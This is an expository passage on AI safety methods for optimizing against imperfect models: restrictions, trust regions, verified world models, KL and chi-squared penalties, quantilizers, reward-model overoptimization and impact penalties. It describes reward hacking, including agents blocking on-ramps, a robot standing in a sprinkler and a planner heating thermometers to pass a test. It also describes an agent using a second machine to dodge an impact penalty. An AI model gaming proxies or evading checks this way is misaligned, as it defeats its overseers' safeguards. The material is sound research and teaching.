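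### The best permitted plan is usually on the boundary

Under the third rule, the planner sets room A to exactly 25 degrees. An optimizer keeps making small changes as long as they improve its score, so it stops either at a peak inside the permitted region or at the edge. The heating bill is a weighted sum, so its lowest value is again at the edge.

Mistakes about the position of the boundary therefore matter much more than they would without an optimizer. Suppose room A actually becomes unsafe at 24 degrees. If its temperature varied evenly between 15 and 25, it would be unsafe a tenth of the time, but the planner makes it unsafe all the time. Imprecise control causes similar trouble. If the thermostat overshoots as often as it undershoots, a plan aimed exactly at the edge will be outside the region half the time.

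The owner can leave a margin, for instance by limiting room A to 24 degrees, which raises the cost from 190 to 192. Likewise, the planner saves 2 for every degree by which someone relaxes the limit or sets it too high. An owner with limited time could calculate this saving for each rule and check the rules with the largest savings most carefully.

### Forbidding one bad plan at a time

People often learn the limits of a model by prohibiting bad plans one at a time as they see them. Suppose the owner sees the first plan for the house and forbids any room below 5 degrees. The planner then heats room A to 65 degrees and the others to 5, at a cost of 110. The owner forbids any room above 40. Now the cheapest plans cost 160, and one of them has rooms at 40, 30, 5 and 5 degrees. The pipes are safe and no room is lethal, but two rooms are too cold to sleep in.

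This is again the problem Yudkowsky describes in *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If an optimizer ranks X highest and people add a penalty that rules out X, its next choice may be the most similar option that avoids the penalty. That option still has most of the properties that made X score well.

Yudkowsky expects the problem to recur when three conditions all hold. The optimizer must be searching for anything that meets its original criterion. The domain must be so rich that people can't be sure they have described every relevant neighbor of X. And the optimizer must lack a complete definition of what people value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because someone who forbids a program to play in the center can inspect the whole board and confirm that no other square serves almost the same purpose. The range of possible drugs is rich enough to meet it, so an AI system that is forbidden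 to make people happy with heroin will very likely find another chemical with a similar effect. Chess is also rich enough, but it fails the third condition because its rules define exactly which positions count as a win.

The house has only four temperatures, so the owner runs out of bad plans to forbid after a few rounds. In a richer domain, each increase in the optimizer's abilities makes available new plans similar to the forbidden ones. Yudkowsky worries that developers will patch the faults they can see in a weak system, find that it behaves well, and conclude that the problem is solved.

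His argument is mostly theoretical, though he notes that businesses often respond to a new law by doing whatever barely satisfies its wording. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* offers an example from computing, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which designed strategies for a naval wargame. The patches were changes to the game's rules, and several times Eurisko found a nearby strategy that the new rules still allowed.

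In the post itself, Armstrong considers whether an AI system could learn from many example patches to infer ones that people have not written, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. He leaves open whether enough examples exist and whether the system would learn to manipulate people instead.

Yudkowsky prefers to list what is permitted. The system would work within categories of strategy that people have approved, and anything they had not considered would be off limits by default. A valid region is a list of this kind. It avoids the endless series of patches, but its categories can still be too coarse. For example, the single word "nonpoisonous" covers a set of molecules with an extremely complicated shape. A short list of foods that people have eaten for centuries would be much easier to get right, but it would exclude most safe foods.

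### The membership test is also a model

Enforcing a valid region requires a test of whether a proposed state belongs to it. The test predicts, usually from a few measurements, whether the coarse model will be right. It is also an approximate model, so it will have its own exceptions.

Suppose one state in a million is exceptional and the test wrongly passes one in a thousand of these. About one in a billion of the states that pass is then exceptional. By the union bound, an optimizer that samples at random can examine a thousand times as many candidates at the same risk, which allows about 10 extra bits of selection. In general, a test that misses a fraction f of the exceptions adds log₂(1/f) bits.

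The test provides much less protection against an optimizer that constructs states. It needs only one state that passes the test even though the coarse model fails there, and it can search for one directly. If the test for the house uses one thermometer per room, a planner that controls a small heater beside each thermometer can pass it with very little heat while the pipes freeze. The owner could add more thermometers, but any version of the test depends on some link between its readings and the state of the house, and the optimizer may be able to break that link.

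### Trust regions in engineering

Engineers use a form of restriction that works well even when no one knows the valid region in advance. They often have a detailed simulation that predicts a design's performance accurately and an approximation that takes less computation. Alexandrov notes in *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO* that the detailed simulation takes too much computation to run at every step of a search, but a design that looks better in the approximation is not guaranteed to be better.

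Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998), in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, combine the two models as follows:

1. At the current design, build a cheap model that agrees with the detailed one in both value and slope.
2. Find the best design according to the cheap model, but stay within a distance δ of the current design. This neighborhood is the *trust region*.
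3. Run the detailed model on the new design and calculate the ratio r of the actual improvement to the predicted improvement.
4. Move to the new design if it is a real improvement. Otherwise, stay at the old one.
5. If r is below about 0.10, shrink the region. If r is above about 0.75, enlarge it. Otherwise, leave it alone.

In the earlier example of model insufficiency, the true relationship was G = M − 0.01M², and the regulator had the rule G = M, which matches the value and slope of G at M = 0. The regulator now applies the method, starting at M = 0 with a radius of 8. At each new point, it fits a straight line with the correct value and slope. It halves the radius after a bad prediction and doubles it after a good one.

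| From M = | To M = | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8.00 | 7.36 | 0.92 | Move, double the radius to 16 |
| 8 | 24 | 13.44 | 10.88 | 0.81 | Move, double the radius to 32 |
| 24 | 56 | 16.64 | 6.40 | 0.38 | Move, keep the radius at 32 |
| 56 | 24 | 3.84 | −6.40 | −1.67 | Stay, halve the radius to 16 |
| 56 | 40 | 1.92 | −0.64 | −0.33 | Stay, halve the radius to 8 |
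| 56 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.33 | Move, keep the radius at 8 |

In the third step, for example, the slope of G at M = 24 is 1 − 0.02 × 24 = 0.52, so the straight line predicts a gain of 0.52 × 32 = 16.64. The true value rises only from 18.24 to 24.64, a gain of 6.4. Because G increased, the regulator takes the step, but the prediction was too inaccurate to justify enlarging the region.

After six steps, G is 24.96, just below its peak of 25.

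The method works because the region surrounds a point where the coarse model has just been checked against the detailed one. If the two agree in value and slope there, shrinking the region enough makes the coarse model as accurate as necessary. Under fairly mild conditions, including that the true objective is smooth and can't improve without limit, Alexandrov and colleagues show that the search converges to a point where the slope is zero, though this may be only a local optimum. They knew of no convergence proof for the earlier engineering practice of limiting steps by intuition.

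The requirement that the models agree at the current design is easy to meet, because engineers can multiply almost any fast model by a correction factor that gives it the right value and slope there. The ratio of actual to predicted improvement can also guide the choice of model. When predictions are poor, engineers can switch to a more detailed approximation instead of shrinking the region, and when predictions are very good, a faster model may be enough.

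The method needs a fine model that is practical to run at every step. For the checkerboard designs, a simulation with smaller elements would expose the false stiffness, but nobody has a comparable simulation of a patient or an economy.

The method also needs steps that people can undo. Rejecting a simulated design wastes only computing time, but someone who tested each step on a real house could not undo a burst pipe. The ratio might give no warning, because the coarse model's predictions could be excellent until the water froze. The region would therefore keep growing, and the step that crossed the freezing point might be the largest so far. The convergence proof excludes such sudden changes by assuming that the objective is smooth.

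Finally, the detailed model has to calculate what people value. If the objective in the house example is only the heating bill, a simple formula predicts it perfectly. The ratio of actual to predicted improvement is then always 1, and the method goes straight to the plan that freezes three rooms. Trust regions only correct errors in predicting the objective, so they don't help when the objective leaves out something people value.

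### World models with guarantees

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose to restrict AI systems by proof. In their approach, a *world model* predicts how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. If the world model is wrong, the proof may not apply to the real system.

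Dalrymple and colleagues require developers to represent the domain in which each part of the world model applies, along with its uncertainty. They also want people to be able to audit or monitor the relevant parts while the system runs. In their most ambitious version, the world model is a verified abstraction of the laws of physics, and the specification also requires that the system never move the world outside the domain where those laws are known to be accurate. The verifier then has to prove, among other things, that the system will keep the world inside that domain.

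The abstraction in this version must be *sound*, meaning that it predicts a set of possible outcomes that always includes the true one. A sound coarse model therefore can't be wrong about an exceptional realization, but it may be uninformative. If a sound model of the four-room house contains only the mean of 20 degrees and the fact that no room is below 0, it must allow each room to be anywhere from 0 to 80 degrees. The verifier could not certify that the pipes will work unless the model also included a rule such as every room being between 15 and 25 degrees. Soundness does not remove the need for fine detail, but when that detail is missing, the verifier fails to find a proof instead of approving a state in which a pipe bursts.

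Physics alone would not be enough even if the computation were feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. For people and other very complex systems, they suggest modeling a set of possible behaviors and verifying that the specification holds for each one.

They also give a simple formula for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

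(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million, this is 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million. As with the union bound, ε has to cover the steps the system actually chooses, where errors may be far more common than in ordinary behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize the general danger in their discussion of empirical tests, where they write that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that conditions will change.

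To relieve optimization pressure, they also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. This is a form of satisficing, so the system can still choose among acceptable plans by another criterion, such as cost.

Critics may object that the world is too complex to model adequately. One reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But a system needs an accurate model only of what affects its own plan. The planner in the house could minimize the bill perfectly without modeling the pipes, while a verifier that protects the owner has to model them.

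Their self-driving car example is more modest. The car has a full set of rules for specified driving scenarios, and monitors check whether the assumptions about those scenarios still hold. If those assumptions are about to fail, a backup system takes over. It enforces fewer safety rules and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings, so its valid region can be larger.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that language models could write such world models as computer programs. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) later examined 135 game models written this way. Of these, 134 passed a mechanical validity check, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. The language models tended to add structure that the games' descriptions did not support, and to omit expected structure from more open-ended situations. Even flawless planning can't compensate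 for a participant missing from the model or a move invented in it.

A model can also be adequate for one purpose but not for another. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a robot's description of its surroundings may be good enough to predict its reward but leave out the contact or occupancy information that a safety rule needs. A proof based on that description would cover only the hazards that the description includes.

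Other recent proposals make the guarantee explicitly conditional. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends that a robot's world model output the limits of its applicability to a separate safety filter, which can accept, change or reject each action. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks designers to specify the signal, threshold, required response and deadline for each assumption they monitor. The deadline matters because detecting a broken assumption doesn't help if it is too late to intervene safely. Both proposals are based on the premise that designers can't settle the valid region before deployment.

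The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI research program, which builds tools for this approach. In *Funded projects*, ARIA asks the theory teams for mathematical languages that let people soundly over-approximate many kinds of system, meaning that the model includes every outcome that could occur. In a November 2025 ARIA interview, the program's leadership described moving from a narrow focus on controlling physical systems to a wider toolkit that also covers software and hardware verification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the updated plan of May 2026 applies these tools to cybersecurity.

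Software is a favorable case, because a program's text specifies its behavior far more completely than any description of a house or a patient does. But programs run on physical chips, and Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. In many memory chips, for example, repeatedly accessing one row of cells can flip bits in neighboring rows, which is impossible under the program's logic. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend the proofs to the hardware, starting with simple sensors, memory devices and processors that provably meet their specifications and reveal any tampering.

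## Penalties on improbable or unusual states

A restriction needs someone to draw a boundary, and the optimizer usually ends up on it. A penalty draws no boundary. The optimizer may choose any state, but it loses points for choosing an unusual one. In general, it maximizes

score(s) − λ × penalty(s),

where the weight λ sets the price of unusualness. This attacks the third premise of the argument, that an optimizer's score takes no account of how typical a realization is.

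### Charging for improbability

Armstrong's version responds to a gap in training data. An AI system that learns to distinguish happy humans from sad ones might end up replacing humans with humanoid robots. Nothing in its training counts against this, because the happy and sad humans in the data were equally human. Armstrong therefore introduces a *feature-preserving reward*, log Q(s), where Q is the probability distribution in the system's old model. States with unfamiliar combinations of features have a low Q, so they lose points. The simplest way to combine this with the ordinary reward R is

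R(s) + α log Q(s).

(Armstrong's main formula instead multiplies log Q(s) by the gap between R(s) and the best reward in training. A state that matches the best reward then has no penalty, however improbable it is.)

In the four-room house, the planner minimizes the heating bill minus α log Q. We assume that room temperatures in ordinary houses vary independently, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Among houses with a mean of 20 degrees, log Q then falls by an eighth of the sum of the rooms' squared departures from 20.

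| Weight α | Room A | Rooms B, C and D | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 18 | 188 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 13.3 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

With a weight of 1, the owner gets a pleasant house and a slightly lower bill without anyone having to tell the planner about pipes, but at 0.1 the planner chooses the lethal plan again. The weight sets how much money a given improbability counts for, and records of ordinary houses don't show what it should be.

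Armstrong thinks his penalty is almost certainly too restrictive to be useful. If time is one of the features, every state after the end of training is improbable, so the system is penalized whatever it does. If all the humans in the training data share some feature, the system is penalized for states that include people who lack it. He suggests exempting some features, such as time, or letting a medical system treat brain activity and digestion as separate even though they go together in healthy people. But each exemption adds another possible source of error.

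The penalty also depends on how finely people describe the state. If every molecule of a gas is equally likely to be anywhere in the container, all exact lists of positions have the same probability density, so a gas in the left half of the container is penalized no more than an evenly spread one. The penalty can differ between them only if it applies to groups of states, such as all those with every molecule on the left. Armstrong suggests grouping similar states, but a grouping based only on temperature and pressure would hide the exception again.

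### Comparing whole distributions

Other penalties compare the distribution P of states that the optimizer produces with the base distribution Q. The KL divergence is

KL = Σ P(s) ln(P(s)/Q(s)), summed over all states s.

If the optimizer makes a state 100 times as common as it was, that state contributes ln 100, or about 4.6, weighted by how often the optimizer now produces it. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

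χ² = Σ P(s) (P(s)/Q(s) − 1).

Both are zero when the optimizer leaves the base distribution unchanged.

KL penalties are common in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers train a reward model on people's judgments of a language model's answers, then train the language model to score well on it. They usually maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where the base is the language model before this training. The penalty is supposed to keep the answers close to those on which the reward model is accurate.

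### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed an agent, the *quantilizer*, that limits the ratio P(s)/Q(s) directly. It ranks actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The base distribution might be the actions a human could take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. With q at 1%, the quantilizer applies about 6.6 bits of selection.

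The guarantee follows from a single inequality, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates from Taylor's work. Keeping only the top fraction q of actions multiplies the probability of each one by at most 1/q:

P(a) ≤ Q(a)/q.

If we multiply both sides by the unmeasured harm of each action and sum over all actions, we find that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behavior. If ordinary behavior does $5 of unmeasured harm on average, a quantilizer with q = 1% does at most $500 on average. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, as long as it is never negative.

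Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. Since nobody knows which actions have the hidden cost, the guarantee must hold even if all of the cost falls on the action whose probability the strategy has increased by the largest factor. The strategy therefore can't increase any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. It gets the best expected score within that limit by increasing the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions by the full 1/q and never choosing the rest.

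In the four-room house, with the same spread of temperatures as before, a quantilizer with q = 1% would set room A to about 24.6 degrees on average, giving a bill of about 191. Lowering q to one in a million would raise room A to about 28.6 degrees and lower the bill to about 183. The saving would less than double, while the limit on hidden harm would become 10,000 times looser.

Unlike a satisficing agent, a quantilizer will seldom build a maximizer to do its work if that action is very rare under the base distribution.

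A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the quality of its base distribution. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent with q = 10% makes ten choices, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of 10¹⁰. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this multiplication, but it requires a base distribution over plans.

Carey examines what happens when the score can also underrate actions. Suppose unmeasured effects are worth −100 for half of all actions and +100 for the other half, so that they average zero under ordinary behavior. If the score ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 50% does 100 units of harm every time. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when there is a limit on how much the score can underrate an action. If the only limit is on how much it can overrate one, either imitation or plain optimization gives a better guarantee.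 With neither limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with misleading scores: driving a car over a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In pinball, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as cheating. Optimizers exploited the score in all three tasks, and quantilizers had higher true performance than the optimizers. But on the hopping task, only the quantilizer with q = 1% did much better than an agent that imitated all the human demonstrations, and on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. In theory, quantilizers should have helped most in pinball, where the score could overrate play but not underrate it. Strict quantilizers also have little data to learn from, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations is fewer than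 four games.

### The same exceptional states under three limits

Suppose again that one state in a million is exceptional. A quantilizer with q = 1% makes every state it can choose 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, and its chi-squared divergence is 99. We can compare three optimizers, each with a limit just loose enough to permit this quantilizer: a KL divergence of at most ln 100, a chi-squared divergence of at most 99, or a ratio of at most 100 for every state.

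Let ε be the exceptional states' share of the base distribution and p their share after optimization. An optimizer that wants the largest possible p leaves all other states in their usual proportions, because changing them would use up some of its limit. The three measures are then

KL = p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)),

χ² = p²/ε + (1 − p)²/(1 − ε) − 1,

largest ratio = p/ε.

Setting each one equal to its limit gives the largest possible p.

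| Limit | Largest p if ε is one in a million | Largest p if ε is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| KL at most 4.6 | 38% | 18% |
| Chi-squared at most 99 | 1% | 0.001% |
| Ratio at most 100 | 0.01% | 0.00000001% |

For KL, a share of 38% makes the exceptional states 380,000 times as common, but the logarithm of that is only 12.8. The first term of the formula is therefore 0.38 × 12.8, or about 4.9, and the second subtracts about 0.3. If each exceptional state does $1 million of damage, the expected damage is $1 under the base distribution, but it can reach about $380,000 under the KL limit, $10,000 under chi-squared and $100 under the ratio limit. If exceptional states were a million times rarer in the base distribution, their largest possible share would fall by roughly half under KL, a thousandfold under chi-squared and a millionfold under the ratio limit.

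An optimizer reaches these worst cases only if exceptional states score high enough to be worth using up the limit. In the earlier example, the scores of typical states followed a standard normal distribution and equaled their true value, while exceptional states scored 6 but were worth 0. An optimizer that maximizes the average score under each limit would produce the following results.

| Limit | Share of exceptional states | Average score | Average true value |
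|---|---|---|---|
| KL at most 4.6 | 16% | 3.14 | 2.17 |
| Chi-squared at most 99 | 0.06% | 2.76 | 2.75 |
| Ratio at most 100 | 0.01% | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The KL limit gives the highest score and the lowest true value. Chi-squared does slightly better than the ratio limit here, because it lets the optimizer favor the best typical states over those that barely make the top 1%.

### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL penalty

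A KL penalty is weak against states that are extremely rare and extremely overrated. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves this for any score with a heavy tail. The proof raises the total probability of all states scoring above a high level t to c/t, for a constant c. These states add at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln(1/P(score > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls to zero as t increases.

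The table shows this for c = 10. The chance that a state scores above t under the base distribution is exp(−√t) in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−t) in the other case.

| Level t | New frequency of scores above t | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.092 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0099 | 10.0 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00001% | 0.0010 | 10.0 |

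The average score rises by at least 10 in every row. With the heavy tail, the optimizer can get this gain while behaving normally almost all the time, so its KL divergence is close to zero. If the extreme scores are errors and true value has a light tail, the optimizer's average true value is barely higher than the base distribution's.

Limits on chi-squared or on the ratio rule out this trick, because raising an event's probability from e⁻¹⁰⁰ to one in a thousand multiplies it by more than 10⁴⁰. A limit on chi-squared keeps the average error within √χ² standard deviations of its usual value if the error has a finite variance. A limit on the ratio requires even less, as the error only has to be nonnegative and have a finite mean.

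The theorem proves only that such policies exist. *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that other policies also score highly and that training may find one of those instead. It also proves that the best policy's true value rises without limit as the KL penalty shrinks, provided that error and true value are independent, both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit.

To see which case applies in practice, the paper examined two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. Most of the rewards looked approximately normal, including those for 16,000 short texts from a language model. The rewards that the medium model gave to 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous. A direct search for overrated texts found one that scored about 1.9 above the language model's average, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would incur a penalty of 13.35 nats and raise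 the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the space, so it could have missed more extreme errors.

One remedy is to limit the size of the reward. This works for some video games, where researchers routinely restrict each change in score to between −1 and 1. It would be dangerous for an agent that trades stocks, because the agent would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

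### What a KL penalty did for language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much optimization a reward model can withstand. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold model's scores.

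The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the curves fit

gold score = d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling,

gold score = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and β was smaller for larger models. Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed its predictions with 60,000.

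Gao and colleagues next varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. At any given KL divergence, a penalty raised the score from the smaller reward model but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected the gold score much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and they tested it with only one size of reward model and one size of language model. The gold model stands in for people, so the experiment leaves out any errors in human judgment.

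Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement. The same number of nats can therefore represent harmless drift in one case and a small, well-aimed change in another. A KL limit based on experience with best-of-N sampling may not suit reinforcement learning.

If reward models have light tails, errors independent of true value would not make the gold score fall. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments depended on true value, for example because answers with large errors also had features that people dislike. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. A reward model trained on data where longer answers were better, for example, might keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

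*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the formula for reinforcement learning fit the results well, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not reduce the decline in quality and may have made it worse. Keeping a robot planner close to an existing policy, as in *Back on Track* (2026), also helped only partly.

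### Penalizing unusual states instead of unusual actions

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from the correlation r between a proxy and true reward under a base policy. In units of standard deviations, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The error's standard deviation is √(1 − r²), so a policy with chi-squared divergence χ² from the base can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). The rest of any gain in the proxy must come from true reward:

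true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

This guarantee requires neither light tails nor independence, but it protects only against mild optimization. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the proxy is normally distributed and an optimizer picks at random from the top quarter of states. The proxy gain is 1.27 and the error can account for at most 1.04, so the true gain is at least 0.23. If the optimizer picks from the top tenth, the proxy gain is 1.76 but the error could be as large as 1.8, so a positive true gain is no longer guaranteed.

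Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that a penalty should compare the states a policy reaches, not just its actions. In one of their simulations, a policy gives insulin to diabetes patients, and its proxy puts too much weight on insulin's cost. If the policy gives slightly less insulin each time, its actions stay close to normal, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, penalties on states and on actions are equivalent.

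The experiments covered five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed, and an optimizer raises it by having self-driving cars block the on-ramps to keep the highway clear. The proxy for pandemic policy leaves out the political damage some decisions cause. In the simplest environment, a robot that waters tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

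| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. For glucose, including states in the penalty accounted for nearly all the difference, since a KL penalty on states and actions reached −48.9. For tomato watering, the choice of divergence also mattered, because the same KL penalty reached only 6.86. The chatbot's small advantage under chi-squared is within the variation between runs. On the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states alone gave the best result, −10.24.

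These figures use the best weight for each penalty. A designer who cannot measure true reward would have to choose the weight some other way. The theorem suggests a weight for the chi-squared penalty based on the correlation r. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that chi-squared penalties on states worked over a wider range of weights than penalties on actions.

### Stopping early

If a KL penalty mostly acts by ending optimization sooner, developers could also choose a stopping point directly. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate this point given a limit on how far the proxy can be from the true reward.

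A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. All possible policies together form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. At first, the optimizer moves straight in the proxy reward's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's, true reward increases as well. When the optimizer hits a face, it has to move along that face instead, which may lead away from the true reward.

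Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most 30 degrees. As long as the optimizer's path is within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction, it is within 90 degrees of every possible true reward, so none of them can fall. Beyond 60 degrees, at least one possible true reward would fall. The optimizer can detect this point because the proxy then improves at less than half its original rate per unit of distance. For a maximum angle θ, the optimizer should stop when that rate drops below sin θ times the original.

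Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule on small artificial problems with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This is a measured rate, which collections of anecdotes can't provide, but it applies to random problems rather than to the proxies people choose. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem, because it has to stop optimization as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if most would keep rising. If someone underestimates the angle, the rule may give no protection.

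### Penalties on impact

Other proposals penalize changes to the world instead of improbable states. Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein suggested penalizing an AI system for the difference between the world with the system switched on and the world as it would be if the system had never been switched on. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. It would penalize an agent for breaking a vase, because the agent could no longer do things that require the vase, and for seizing control of a factory, because the agent could then do much more.

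Armstrong objects that "power" and "side effects" are themselves coarse concepts. In typical situations, an agent that preserves its attainable utility also gains little power and does little damage. But an optimizer under this penalty has a reason to look for situations where it can preserve its attainable utility and still gain power or do damage. For example, it might have a second machine do the disruptive work while its own measured abilities stay the same. Armstrong therefore regards the penalty as another case of model splintering, and he thinks it could work if people found a way to extend its concepts to unfamiliar situations.

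### Rare states that are good and common states that are bad

All these methods use distance from ordinary behavior as a proxy for where a coarse model fails. The proxy is imperfect because an improbable state may not violate any law that matters, and the model can also be wrong about states that occur every day.

Suppose one plan in a million is a disaster with a high score, and another one in a million is a breakthrough like the heat pump. A quantilizer with q = 1% chooses the disaster at most once in 10,000 times, but the same limit applies to the breakthrough. KL and chi-squared limits also restrict the two equally if they have the same score. If ordinary behavior never includes heat pumps, their base probability is zero, and no finite limit allows them.

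Suppose the coarse model overrates 1% of ordinary states. A quantilizer with q = 1% might then choose only from those states. Total cholesterol was misleading even for ordinary diets, so a program that recommended only common diets could still have harmed patients. The base distribution can also become outdated. If the owner of the four-room house learned what is normal during a mild winter, a heating plan that was ordinary that year could let the pipes freeze in a colder one.

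The base distribution can matter more than the penalty. A quantilizer that starts from circuits designed by engineers would seldom violate digital logic, but one that starts from random strings of bits, as Thompson's search did, might do so often.

Armstrong makes the related complaint that a quantilizer's q parameter contains no information about when caution is necessary. He would prefer a system that acts normally while its concepts still apply and becomes cautious when they start to break down.

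## Detecting that the coarse model has stopped working

Several researchers, including Armstrong, have proposed systems that look for evidence that a concept or prediction has broken down, and slow down, ask for help or stop only if they find it. Unlike a quantilizer, such a system could adopt an unfamiliar device like the heat pump if it found no such evidence.

### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong explains model splintering with an example he borrows from Yudkowsky. Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night, and bleggs are furry blue eggs that glow. Suppose an AI system handles only these objects, and its reward is the number of red ones.

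The system then acquires a finer model that also includes texture, shape and glow, and it has to restate its reward in terms of all four features. Armstrong calls a restatement a *refactoring* if it gives the same reward as before in every situation that the old model covered. Counting smooth objects is a refactoring, and so is counting cubes. So is any weighted sum

α × red + β × smooth + γ × cubes + δ × dark,

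where each word stands for the number of objects with that feature and the weights add up to 1.

| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Count cubes | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark red cube with fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Dark red egg, smooth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

Examining more ordinary rubes and bleggs can't reveal which version people meant, because the versions disagree only on unusual objects, such as a furry red cube.

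Some refactorings are absurd, such as "count red objects, except this particular one". If they counted, any new object would split the reward. Armstrong therefore considers only *natural* refactorings, which are simple to state, and says that a reward splinters when two natural refactorings clearly disagree. He admits that the definition doesn't settle what counts as simple or how much disagreement matters. Whether a reward splinters can even depend on whether someone writes a feature as "temperature" or as "difference from the standard temperature".

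The order of the steps matters too. Suppose the system first meets a wider range of objects while it still models only color. It keeps counting red objects because it has no alternative. If it learns about shape afterward, its reward is already "count red objects", so nothing looks ambiguous. But in the training data, red objects and cubes were the same objects, so people may have meant either. Armstrong concludes that a system should compare each new model directly with the training environment instead of with its latest interpretation.

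This comparison can reveal a problem that nobody anticipated. In Armstrong's example, all the rubes in training contained palladium and all the bleggs contained vanadium, but neither the system nor its supervisor knew this. When the system later learns about the metals and finds many rubes containing vanadium, its reward splinters, a sign that the world has changed.

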